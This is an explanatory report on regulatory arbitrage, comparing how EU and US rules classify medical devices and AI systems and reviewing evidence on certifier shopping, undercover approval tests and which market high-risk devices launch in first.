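# Differing risk classifications and regulatory arbitrage in AI: evidence from medical devices and model releases

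## Risk classes, launch order and what a firm gains from choosing its regulator

Governments mostly regulate risky products by sorting them into a few categories, called risk classes in device law and risk tiers in AI law. A product's category determines how much scrutiny it gets before sale and how closely regulators watch it afterwards. Each country draws up its own categories (the 27 members of the European Union share theirs), and the same product is often classified differently in different places. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk use of AI, so its maker will have to meet requirements such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight before selling it in the EU. The United States has no federal law that sorts AI systems by risk. American employers who use the same software must still obey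 the laws against discrimination in hiring, and some states and cities have added their own rules.

A company that sells in both places can comply with both sets of rules, or it can take advantage of the differences between them. Lawyers call the second approach regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a product or business to fall under lighter rules without changing what it does in substance. The idea comes from finance and tax. Frank Partnoy, writing about derivatives in 1997, described transactions designed to profit from differences between laws. Victor Fleischer, in a 2010 article, defined it more broadly as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) gives both definitions and repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation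 but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, and goes on doing the same business.

In medical devices and AI, people use "regulatory arbitrage" to mean several things. Sequencing is choosing the order of countries in which to seek approval or launch. Certifier shopping is choosing, among bodies that apply the same law, the one most likely to be lenient. Europe's device system, where mostly private certifiers compete for clients, has had scandals of this kind. Withholding is not offering a product, or offering it late, in a market with stricter or less certain rules. Relocation is moving the company, its contracts or its computers to another country.

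Classification shopping means describing a product, or choosing a jurisdiction, so that the product falls into a lower tier. Pollman gives the example of Pandora, an internet radio company that bought a terrestrial radio station so that it could count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties. A related tactic is to get two regulators to classify the same thing differently. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, describes a financial instrument that is debt to the tax authorities and equity to bank regulators, and concludes that inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself. Two regimes may have different reasons for classifying. That justification is weaker for medical devices, since the American and European regulators are both trying to protect patients.

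Strictly, only some of this is arbitrage. Classification shopping and relocation fit Fleischer's definition. Certifier shopping fits the looser wording of Annelise Riles, a scholar of financial law whom Pollman quotes, which covers differences "of law or regulatory practice". Withholding does not really fit, because the firm gives up the sales instead of escaping the rules. Sequencing partly fits, because the product eventually faces every review, but patients in the first country use it before the strictest reviewer has looked at it.

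### Who checks a medical device

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, governed since May 2021 by the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Class I includes bandages, class IIa hearing aids, class IIb ventilators, and class III heart valves and other devices whose failure can kill. For most class I devices, the maker signs its own declaration that the product meets the law. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Scrutiny rises with the class, and for certain class III implants the notified body must also consult an EU expert panel. The maker can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the single market. The maker chooses from dozens of notified bodies and pays the one it picks.

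The United States has three classes of medical device and one reviewer, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most class I devices go on sale without FDA review. Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, which is based on clinical evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predecessor to compare it to can take a separate path called De Novo.

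EU and US device classes share numerals but don't match exactly. An EU class III device is not automatically class III in the US, and US class II covers much of what the EU divides between IIa and IIb. An FDA examiner reviewing a 510(k) file mostly compares the device with an older one, whereas an EU notified body checks it against general requirements for safety and performance. In both systems, though, a device's class depends heavily on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares. The same camera software might be a photo organiser or a cancer detector depending on what its maker writes on the label.

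### The tiers of the EU's AI Act

The EU applied the same method to AI in a law it published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026. The highest risk class covers practices the EU bans outright. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026.

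High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as scoring exams, deciding on loans or recruiting staff, or because it is a product that other EU laws already regulate, or a safety component of one. AI in a surgical robot falls into the second group, where device law and AI law overlap. Where the product law gives equal or stronger protection, the amended Act lets the Commission reduce the overlapping AI duties, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

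The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Everything else is minimal risk, and its makers have no duties under the tier system.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large language models behind chatbots and many other products. Nobody can predict all the uses of such a model, so risk tiers based on use do not suit it. The EU regulates these models by capability, and presumes that a model needs extra duties once its training passes a certain amount of computation. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model could therefore be subject to both sets of rules, one for the model and one for the tool.

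According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, duties for the listed high-risk uses start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. Both dates were postponed, partly because Europe's standards bodies missed two 2025 deadlines for the technical standards that makers were to follow. So a company that redesigns or holds back a high-risk product in late 2026 is reacting to duties that do not yet apply.

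### Why moving the company gains little

Relocation works well in finance because traders can book a contract almost anywhere. Riles (2014) opens *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* with the American insurer AIG, whose subsidiary traded from a London office, largely out of reach of American regulators, until its losses nearly bankrupted the parent in 2008 and left American taxpayers liable for $182 billion. Medical device makers have less room to relocate, because a pacemaker has to go into a patient who lives in a particular country.

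Device law and the AI Act both attach their duties to that country. Article 2 of the Act covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. The Act therefore covers a recruitment firm in Singapore that scores candidates for an office in Paris, even if its software and servers stay in Singapore. Similarly, a foreign device maker needs an authorised representative to sell in the EU and an agent in the United States to sell there, and it faces the same risk classes as a local competitor.

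Facebook's change of terms in 2018 shows what relocation can and cannot do for a firm. Shortly before the EU's new privacy law took effect, the company arranged to move responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office to its American headquarters, which put those users under less strict privacy rules. Changing the terms for people inside the EU would have achieved nothing, because the new law applied to them wherever Facebook handled their data.

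A firm that wants lighter treatment in a market it means to sell in can therefore change only the product's description, the certifier where there is one, and the timing. The AI Act limits what the firm can do with the description, because it defines a system's intended purpose by the instructions, the promotional and sales material, and the technical documentation together. A maker cannot tell the regulator that its program merely files CVs and then advertise that it finds the best candidates, though it can tone down the advertisement as well.

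### A firm with two markets

Some invented numbers show what timing is worth. A firm has one product and five years in which to sell it. In market A it would earn 20 million a year, and the review there takes two years and costs 15 million. In market B it would earn 12 million a year, after a review of half a year that costs 3 million. The firm has one small regulatory team and can file only one application at a time. (There is no discounting, so a million in year five counts the same as a million today.)

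If the firm starts with B, it sells there for four and a half years and earns 54, or 51 after the fee. It files in A at the half-year mark, gets its answer two years later, and sells there for the remaining two and a half years, earning 50, or 35 after the fee. The total is 86. If the firm starts with A, it earns 45 there (60 less the fee of 15) and then 27 in B (30 less the fee of 3), for a total of 72.

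The fees are the same in either order, so the difference of 14 comes entirely from delayed sales. Starting with B delays sales in A by half a year and costs 10, while starting with A delays sales in B by two years and costs 24. Starting with A would be the better choice only if A brought in more than 48 a year, four times as much as B.

The sum is the same whether B's reviewers are careless or well staffed. A richer firm that could file in both countries on the same day would earn 96, and it would still launch in B eighteen months before A without having chosen an order.

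Now suppose B adopts the same review as A, which takes two years and costs 15 million. If the firm starts with A, it earns 45 million there. By the time it could sell in B, only one year would be left, and sales of 12 million would not cover the 15 million fee, so it skips B. If it starts with B, it earns 21 million there and then 5 million in A, for a total of 26 million. The firm therefore launches in A instead of starting with B, and people in B never get the product.

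B's new rules caused the change, so in a sense the firm is avoiding strict rules, but it is willing to file in A under the same rules. It passes over B because B is the smaller market, its review is now as slow as A's, and the firm has only one team. B alone is still worth 21, so a firm with two teams would file in both and earn 66.

In the last variation, classification shopping, B keeps its slow review and the firm narrows its claims in A. It might stop saying that its software detects tumours and say only that it arranges scans for a radiologist to read. Some customers lose interest, and profit in A drops from 20 to 15 a year, but the product now falls into a lower class with a half-year review that costs 3. The firm earns 64.5 in A instead of 45.

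The incentive is strong. In market A alone, the firm would come out ahead even if narrowing its claims cut its annual profit to 11, a little over half its original level. The quick answer from A also frees the team to file in B after six months, and two and a half years of sales there add another 15. People in B get the product because it was put in a lower class in A.

| Rules in the two markets | Firm starts with A | Firm starts with B |
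|---|---|---|
| A slow, B quick | 45 + 27 = 72 | 51 + 35 = 86 |
| Both slow | 45, skips B | 21 + 5 = 26 |
| A quick after narrower claims, B slow | 64.5 + 15 = 79.5 | 21 + 34.5 = 55.5 |

Whether the narrower claim is an abuse depends on how radiologists use the software, which the numbers don't measure. If they use it only to arrange scans, the firm has described its product honestly and the lower class is the right one. If they still use it to find tumours, and the firm knows this, the firm has obtained a lower class for essentially the same product by changing its label.

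Launch order is poor evidence that a firm is looking for weak rules, because it also depends on market size and on the speed, cost and predictability of review. The example leaves out predictability by assuming that the firm knows every review time in advance. A start-up with eighteen months of cash that cannot tell whether review in A will take one year or four almost has to begin in B, however good B's reviewers are.

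### What would count as evidence

Predictions that AI developers will game the risk tiers are common. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects that developers may split up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay under regulatory thresholds, and that regulated firms will have reason to move functions across borders. This seems plausible, and the invented firm above would readily split up or rebrand its systems, but Paz offers no data. Three tests help to distinguish cases where arbitrage happened from those where it is only plausible.

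The best evidence that firms responded to a risk tier is a shift in where they filed, what they claimed or when they launched after a rule changed in one place but not in another. A gap between two launch dates is much weaker evidence. A company's statement that the law made it hold back a product is some evidence, though the company may also be lobbying against that law.

Firms can respond to risk tiers without hurting anyone if the lighter review is good enough. Testing whether people were harmed requires comparing recalls, injuries or deaths among products that took the lighter route with those among products that took the stricter one. Ideally, the comparison would also count the people who went without something useful during the stricter review. Researchers have done parts of this for medical devices, but the records for AI are thin.

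Laws differ everywhere, but firms exploit only some of the differences, so the remaining test is what limited the behaviour. Fleischer listed five constraints: legal rules against avoidance, transaction costs, professional reputation, ethics and politics. He thought reputation and ethics had almost no effect in practice. Pollman adds public tolerance, using Uber as an example. London's transport authority refused Uber a new licence in 2017, partly because the company had used a software tool to evade enforcement officers in other cities. Uber regained a licence in 2018, for a shorter period, only after accepting closer oversight. Pollman also points out that laws come in bundles, so a developer that chooses a country for its light AI rules must also accept its customers, courts and labour market.

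Riles doubts that coordinating rules across countries is enough to prevent regulatory arbitrage, though most officials would try it first, on the theory that nobody can exploit a difference that no longer exists. When the G20 governments agreed on new rules for banks after 2008, financiers moved transactions to non-bank institutions that the rules did not cover. Riles argues that harmonising can even open new gaps, because countries enact the agreed rules at different speeds. She would instead settle which country's rules apply where several could, and leave the rules themselves different. Device regulators have tried versions of both approaches, through shared classification rules and arrangements for using one another's assessments.

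## Choosing among Europe's medical device certifiers

European governments harmonised their medical device rules in the 1990s through three directives, a type of EU law that each country writes into its own statutes. The directives covered powered implants such as pacemakers, laboratory tests, and most other devices. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey also adopted them, creating a single market of 32 countries. On paper, a device faced the same requirements and the same classes in all of them.

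The countries did not share a reviewer, though. As under today's law, the maker chose and paid its own notified body. It could pick one in any member state, regardless of where it was based or meant to sell, and no other country reviewed the device before sale. In a House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013), Andrew Miller, the Labour MP who chaired the Science and Technology Committee, said that a maker turned down by one body could go to another, and that the first refusal counted as commercially confidential.

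Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten notified bodies and each would catch a dangerous implant 90% of the time. A maker with a single attempt gets the implant certified 10% of the time. A maker that can try all ten in turn, with each body judging independently and unaware of earlier refusals, gets it certified about 65% of the time, because the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Real reviewers would tend to spot the same flaws, which lowers the 65% figure. But a maker that has heard which body is most lenient needs only one attempt.

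Fees make the problem worse, because a body that refuses a device may lose the client and the income from annual checks. A maker may get lenient treatment without ever switching, because the body knows the maker could switch.

Governments were supposed to guard against this by designating only competent bodies and monitoring them afterwards. They did so unevenly, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025), a staff assessment published alongside a proposal to simplify device law. The directives were imprecise about how to designate and monitor notified bodies. National authorities, manufacturers and the notified bodies themselves reported major differences in how thoroughly the bodies examined clinical evidence and in whether they made unannounced inspections. National regulators met in working groups to align their practice,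 but attendance was voluntary and the groups' guidance was unenforceable. Manufacturers and notified bodies also disagreed about risk classes, and authorities in 11 countries reported 167 decisions on such disputes between 2014 and 2021.

So makers had the opportunity and a motive to shop for a certifier. It is harder to establish whether they did, partly because regulators kept poor records. In 2011 the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported in *Europeans are left to their own devices* that the UK regulator did not know precisely which devices in the highest risk class were cleared for use in the country.

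### The fake hip

In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as representatives of a Chinese device company and asked 14 notified bodies in five countries for quotations to certify a hip implant they had invented. The all-metal implant, the Changi TMH, was based on a design that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide in 2010. In their dossier, the reporters disclosed that the hip had released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body in tests. There were 78 notified bodies at the time, according to *Undercover action* (Godlee, 2012), a column by the BMJ's editor.

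*BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a BMJ press release reprinted by Medical Xpress, reports most of what the certifiers said. Prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, plus the cost of annual checks, and some bodies also competed on speed and on the success rates they promised. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. An official at ITC, a Czech body, said it was on the side of manufacturers and their products, not patients, though ITC later said it complied fully with the law. Someone at a Turkish body called certification a "money making business". A Hungarian body said clients rarely if ever failed. EVPU, in Slovakia, offered to "cross the line" and advise on the application it would be assessing.

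Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* also reports that an executive at the Budapest office of SGS explained how a Hungarian company could front for the Chinese-made hip so that it could be sold as European. SGS replied that this was a proper conversation about own-brand labelling, and that its technical review would have found the problems and the hip would not have received a CE mark. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales presentation in Seoul by a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body and said it had more than 1,000 clients.

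Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a news site, reports that four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant. Hungary's health authority investigated the Hungarian bodies. According to *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, from Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, these bodies knew the product's risks and made no offer, signed no contract and issued no certificate, because they had too little data about it. The Hungarian government had its own reputation to protect, but its findings don't contradict the reporters, who never claimed to have a Hungarian certificate.

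Accounts differ on how close the hip came to approval. Godlee says that the reporters formally submitted the dossier to one body, in Slovakia, which accepted the design and said it would approve the device subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. A Newcastle University summary (2013) says that a Czech body also gave provisional approval, and that its fee depended on whether the application passed. Miller also told the Commons that bodies in both countries were prepared to approve the hip. Godlee's account is safer to rely on because her journal ran the test. It suggests that the Czech approval was a promise made in a meeting.

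The test is fairly strong evidence about certifiers. Several bodies discredited themselves in what they told a prospective client about a hip implant whose own paperwork described a hazard, and one of them took a payment and accepted the design. But the reporters had no factory to show, so they could not test the last stage of review. The 14 bodies were also not a random sample, and a salesman's promises may not bind the people who review the file.

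The journalists' investigation is much weaker as evidence about manufacturers, because only the journalists were seeking a certifier in it. A week after the story ran, UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012) announced that Miller's committee had evidence of makers seeking approval in the member states with the least stringent regimes. Miller was more careful in the debate four months later, saying that the committee had heard concern that some countries' bodies might be applying lower standards, and that "we simply do not know how widespread the problem is."

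*Access to Notified Bodies Research and Market Engagement 2016* (Hagerty, Howell and Lindsay, 2016), a small study for Scotland's economic development agency, has the best information on what ordinary firms did. It draws on interviews with four of the five British notified bodies and six Scottish device companies. Most of the companies used a British body that the regulator or a consultant had recommended, and stayed with it. Customers seldom left, but when they did it was often over price or a bad experience such as a failed certification. A firm that leaves after a failed certification may well be looking for a more lenient body, but it may also have a sound device and reasonably want a second opinion. The interviews can't distinguish these cases, and they would miss any firm that went straight to an easier body abroad.

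### The mandarin net

The second undercover test became famous through the Implant Files, a series on device safety that began on November 25, 2018. Lenzer (2018), in the BMJ, counts 252 journalists from 36 countries who worked on the series. Columbia Journalism Review's *Under the skin of ICIJ's Implant Files* (2018) dates the start of the test to 2014, when Jet Schouten, a reporter for the Dutch broadcaster AVROTROS, took the net from a bag of mandarin oranges and presented it as vaginal mesh, an implant that supports weakened tissue in the pelvis. An Oxford professor helped her team compile the dossier.

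The application stated that 30% of women who received the product would suffer permanent injury, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, whose account involves three notified bodies. One of them, in Austria, saw "no problem" with approving the net, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*. Device manufacturers objected to how newspapers told the story. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *La réplique des fabricants* reports that no notified body ever issued a CE mark for the net, because Schouten stopped before the process ended.

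That objection is fair, and it limits the mesh test in the same way as the hip test. But the 30% figure was in the application, so a reviewer could have found it without visiting a factory. Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association, issued its *Team NB Statement* (2018) the day before the series appeared, saying that its members worked within a strict framework and put patient safety first.

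### Why the PIP implants are a different problem

For several years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women around the world. The scandal drew intense attention to notified bodies from late 2011, and people often cite it together with the fake hip.

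The PIP case was not one of certifier shopping, because the material PIP submitted for approval was acceptable and it did not need a lenient reviewer. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, failed later, when it was supposed to check what the factory was using. In *The History of PIP implants and their regulation by TUV Rhineland*, Mercer, a surgeon who chaired an advisory group to the UK regulator, told Parliament that TÜV Rheinland let PIP's managers know when its inspectors were coming, and that PIP's owner then replaced the industrial silicone on site with the approved material for the visit.

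Any certifier that announced its visits could have missed PIP's use of the wrong silicone, regardless of how PIP had chosen that certifier. Miller called the case deliberate fraud and said the regulatory system had not failed. That seems too generous, since an unannounced inspection might have found the silicone years earlier. Surprise inspections are the remedy that fits PIP, and rules about choosing a certifier would not have helped.

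### Removing the weakest certifiers

The notified bodies made the first change themselves. Their association, Team-NB, announced in *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants* (2012), a reply to the hip story, that its voluntary code of conduct on competence and assessment practice would become mandatory for members. A notified body could presumably still avoid the code by staying outside the association.

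In September 2013 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) set detailed, binding rules for what a body had to prove before a government could designate it and how the government had to monitor it afterwards. The regulation applied to the directives on implants and general devices but not to the one on laboratory tests. Countries could no longer assess their own applicants alone. Inspectors from two other member states and the Commission now took part, so a government that wanted to favour a local certifier had to do so in front of outsiders. In the same period the Commission told notified bodies to make unannounced audits, and by 2016, as Hagerty and colleagues describe, they were sending two auditors to each manufacturer at least once every three years.

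The MDR, which the EU adopted in 2017, kept the joint assessments and made every existing body apply again. Article 39 provides for a team of three experts, one from the Commission and two from countries other than the applicant's. The team examines the application, visits the body and gives an opinion on its plan for correcting any faults. The national authority still decides whether to designate the body. Designation has taken 1,041 days on average, although the most recent applicants took 745.

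The number of notified bodies almost doubled between the start of the system and 2012 as new countries joined the EU, according to Team-NB. It then fell from 78 in October 2012 to about 60 in 2016, and 51 held an MDR designation in October 2025. Only 45 of those 51 had previously been designated under the directives. Another 12 applications were pending.

The count of certifiers doesn't show whether the missing ones were lenient. Some gave up device work for commercial reasons, and the bodies that Hagerty and colleagues interviewed expected the cost of the new rules to push out more. These pressures could have driven out careful small certifiers as well as careless ones.

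### The rules against shopping

Article 53 of the MDR restricts shopping among notified bodies. A maker can still choose its notified body, but it may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. The directives already made applicants declare that no other body had the same application. The larger change is that a maker must tell its chosen body about any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. Without the rule on withdrawals, a maker that expected a refusal could withdraw first and keep a clean record. When a maker withdraws, the notified body must also inform all the others.

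In the example of ten bodies, the second reviewer would now know that the first had said no, and could ask why. That should remove most of the advantage of repeated attempts if makers are honest and the notices arrive. For years the notices had no compulsory channel. The Commission built a database for them, Eudamed, but its module for notified bodies and certificates was voluntary from 2021. The Commission set May 28, 2026 as the date its use would become mandatory.

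The duty to notify other bodies begins only once the maker has lodged an application, according to *Requirements relating to notified bodies* (2025), guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee of national device regulators. Earlier enquiries are not recorded. The reporters in the hip investigation approached 14 bodies and applied to one, and a real manufacturer could still do the same without breaking Article 53. Miller's committee had asked for a public record of every approach to any notified body, which would have included such enquiries.

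However, a manufacturer that shops around today should learn less. Before an application, a body may discuss price, timetable and procedure, but it must not review clinical data, because the guidance treats that as consultancy. It may tell a manufacturer what the law requires but not how to comply. The guidance also covers the body's parent and sister companies, which seems aimed at arrangements like the one in Seoul, where one group offered both certification and advice. Staff pay must not depend on the results of assessments, even through a bonus that rises with the share of devices approved.

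The manufacturer still pays the certifier. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012) records that when the Commission asked for views on reform in 2008, a few respondents proposed paying notified bodies from a fund financed by the whole industry. That would have removed the motive to please individual clients, but the MDR did not include it. Most respondents opposed giving the EU's medicines agency a larger role because they feared delay and higher costs.

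Under Article 51, when a maker and its notified body disagree about a device's risk class, the authority in the maker's home country decides. If another country designated the body, the two authorities consult first. A member state can also ask the Commission to settle a device's class for the whole EU, but nobody had used the EU-level procedures by the time of the 2025 evaluation. A voluntary procedure for borderline products, in which national authorities compare their views, took 347 days on average and produced a non-binding opinion.

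A dispute can be referred only if the maker and the body disagree, so a class that both accept is not referred even if it is too low. The body has to check the class before it quotes a price, so a maker could ask several bodies which class they would assign and apply to the one that named the lowest. No figures show whether makers do this. The temptation is probably greatest where the class is open to argument, as it often is for diagnostic software.

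### Has shopping declined?

Nobody measured certifier shopping under the directives, so there is no baseline for comparison, and the available statistics are indirect. Decisions on classification disputes fell from 167 under the two older device directives to 23 under the MDR, though the MDR figure covers slightly fewer countries and a slightly different period. The European Commission warns against inferring a cause from the drop, because fewer disputes may only mean that going to court is slow and expensive. Many devices had also not yet been through the new system.

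Data on refusals are a little more informative. A survey in the evaluation broke down 1,149 refused applications by reason. Notified bodies refused 631 because they lacked the authority to certify the product, 179 because the application was incomplete, and 148 because the maker had misjudged the product's class or whether it was a medical device at all. So notified bodies do sometimes reject a maker's choice of class, but the survey did not track whether another body later accepted those 148 applications.

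Judging by capacity figures, a shortage of certifiers probably did as much to limit shopping as Article 53 did, at least at first. In 2016 half of the notified bodies in the Scottish study were taking no new clients, and the shortage worsened in the MDR's first years. A maker that struggles to find any certifier can't hold out for a lenient one. If the shortage did limit shopping, the new rules are only starting to be tested, because the Commission now estimates that the bodies' capacity for medical devices is back to about its level under the directives, and they may start competing for clients again.

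The lack of a major safety crisis under the MDR so far is also thin evidence, because many devices on sale still rely on certificates from the old system. On certain conditions, these can remain valid until the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. By October 2024, notified bodies had received 28,069 applications under the MDR and issued 10,554 certificates.

Notified bodies still differ. Other countries help vet a new certifier, but after that its own government monitors it, without direct central oversight, and governments do this differently. Manufacturers who responded to the Commission tended to say that assessments had become less consistent than under the directives. That may partly reflect their irritation with a stricter law, but doctors complain too. BioMed Alliance (2025), which speaks for European medical societies, warned that manufacturers still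 can't predict the results when different bodies review similar devices. Prices are also hard to compare because, although all notified bodies publish their fees, most don't use the standard template.

Makers therefore still have reason to choose a certifier carefully, although the evaluation suggests that they now worry more about delay and unpredictability than about refusal. A new certificate covering both the product and the maker's quality system usually takes 13 to 24 months. Some firms have responded by launching in the United States first and choosing a European certifier later.

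## High-risk devices that reached Europe years before the United States

From the 1990s until recently, companies with a new heart implant, including American ones, usually sold it in Europe for some time before American hospitals could buy it. Some firms now launch in the United States first. Launch order is easier to study than certifier shopping, because when the FDA approves a high-risk device, it must by law publish a summary that covers the device's earlier sales abroad.

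### Performance and effectiveness

The European directives required the maker of a class III device to show that the device was safe and performed as intended, while American law requires evidence that it is safe and effective. A coronary stent, a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery, might perform as intended if doctors can place it and the artery stays open. To show that it is effective, the maker may need a large trial comparing rates of heart attack, death and repeat procedures between patients who receive it and patients who receive another stent. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, liken the European requirement to the first two phases of drug testing and the American one to the third, which uses large trials.

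Their data cover coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. Before a typical stent entered the American market, its trials had enrolled 1,313 patients and lasted 28 months in total. For stents entering Europe, the figures were 280 patients and 19 months, based only on the fifth that had a published trial. Most trials in both markets followed patients for a year, so the extra months in the American trials went mainly to recruiting more patients. An industry estimate put the cost of each month at $1.6 million.

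Congress gave the FDA its main powers over devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant, injured several thousand women. European governments wrote their general device directive in 1993. After a long and frustrating effort to harmonise rules on food and drugs, they wanted to avoid detailed and duplicated government approvals, and they took the same approach to toys and pressure vessels. Grennan and Town argue that the difference between the two standards therefore had little to do with demand for any particular device, which makes it useful for studying what firms do when rules differ.

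Stents are among the better-tested devices, though. The American standard was stricter than the European one, but often less strict than its reputation suggested. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review of 20 studies, describe an analysis of the trials behind 78 cardiovascular devices that went through premarket approval between 2000 and 2007. About two-thirds of the applications relied on a single study. Only 27% of the studies were randomised, and the average study enrolled 308 patients.

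### How long American patients waited

The most complete count comes from Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*. They examined the 379 class III therapeutic devices that the FDA approved through premarket approval from 2013 to 2023. They excluded devices with diagnostic uses (and so AI software that reads scans), earlier FDA authorisations or missing documents. This left 230 devices, half of them cardiovascular. Companies had launched 184 of these, or 80%, outside the United States first. For the 121 whose foreign approval date was in the FDA's files, the median gap between foreign and FDA approval was 5.1 years, and for a quarter it was nine years or more.

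The FDA's review, which took a median of just under a year from application to decision, accounts for a small part of the gap. The rest came before companies applied, while they ran trials, raised money or had not yet decided to enter the American market. Devices that qualified for special treatment, such as priority review, got through the FDA in about eight months, but their median gap was 5.7 years, slightly longer than for the whole group. Faster review would therefore not have closed much of the gap.

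The sample contains only devices that eventually won American approval. It leaves out devices that European hospitals used but that were never submitted to the FDA, devices that were abandoned after failing in Europe, and devices whose makers were still running American trials in 2023. The true share of high-risk devices that started abroad is therefore probably above 80%. The excluded group can be large. Grennan and Town counted 109 stent products on sale in Europe and 21 in the United States over the ten years they studied, and 81% of the European products were not sold in the United States. Those products were mostly minor, but they made up 23% of the stents that European doctors implanted.

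For stents that reached both markets, the average gap was 10 months, or 17 months for the more advanced drug-releasing stents. That is much shorter than Kadakia's five years, probably because the stents in the study were second-generation or later products, and most came from companies that already sold stents. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, looked at newer treatments. Of 27 heart and blood-vessel devices with a CE mark, seven also had American authorisation, which came three to seven years later.

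Devices that did not need premarket approval provide better evidence on cause. If firms went to Europe first because the FDA demanded more clinical evidence, the gap should be shorter where the FDA demanded less, and it was. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) identified 309 cardiovascular, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The FDA also authorised 206 of them, and 129 of those (63%) had European approval first. The median gap was 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval and one month for devices that took the 510(k) route, which usually needs no clinical trial, according to the cardiology news site TCTMD in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*.

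Grennan and Town ran a similar check on artery-widening balloons, which are class II in the United States and face similar requirements in Europe. More balloon products were on sale in Europe, but on average they reached the two markets at the same time. Kramer and colleagues describe an industry-backed study that found the same pattern, with a gap of about three years for devices needing premarket approval and about four months for those needing 510(k) clearance. By 2010 the 510(k) gap had fallen to 18 days. They call the study's methods obscure, but its results agree with those of the other studies.

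Launching in Europe first was common, and the difference in required evidence explains much of it. It has since become less common. Kadakia and colleagues count 2 American-first launches in 2013 and 12 in 2023, and the rise in the proportion is unlikely to be chance. They suggest that the FDA's faster routes for promising devices contributed, but these can't explain most of the rise, because only 9 of the 46 American-first devices had a designation for any such route. The FDA had also adopted a "first in the world" goal for devices, which, according to WHYY's *U.S. goal to be 'first' on devices worries former regulators*, alarmed some of its former officials. The stricter law that the EU adopted in 2017 may also have pushed firms toward the United States.

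### Recalls after an early launch

Hwang and colleagues also tracked their 309 devices up to January 2016. Regulators or makers issued safety alerts or recalls for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for time, device type, regulatory route and company size, the researchers estimated that devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, because so few of the devices approved first in the United States had alerts or recalls. For recalls alone, the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

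Kadakia and colleagues cite Hwang's paper, among others, for the claim that American-first devices are riskier. This looks like a mistake, because Hwang's paper found the opposite. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025) also reports a greater risk for devices approved first in the EU. After FDA approval, companies in Kadakia's own data recalled 32% of the devices that had launched abroad first (58 of 184), compared with 20% of the American-first ones (9 of 46). With so few American-first devices, the difference could be due to chance. Those devices also had less time for problems to appear, because American-first launches were more frequent in later years.

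Hwang's result is the best evidence that early European launch was associated with more safety problems, and it has at least two possible explanations. European certifiers may have passed faulty devices that the FDA's trials would have caught. Or companies may have taken their least mature products to Europe first, and those products would have had more problems wherever they started. Hwang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, writing that products "introduced earlier in their development cycle" are more likely to raise the risk of harm. The distinction matters for policy because, if immature products are the problem, asking Europe's certifiers to be more careful would help less than making companies finish their trials.

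The 232 devices also include 103 that the FDA had not authorised, so the raw comparison of 27% with 14% mixes firms that went to Europe first with firms that went only to Europe. Hwang's statistical model included a separate variable for the Europe-only devices.

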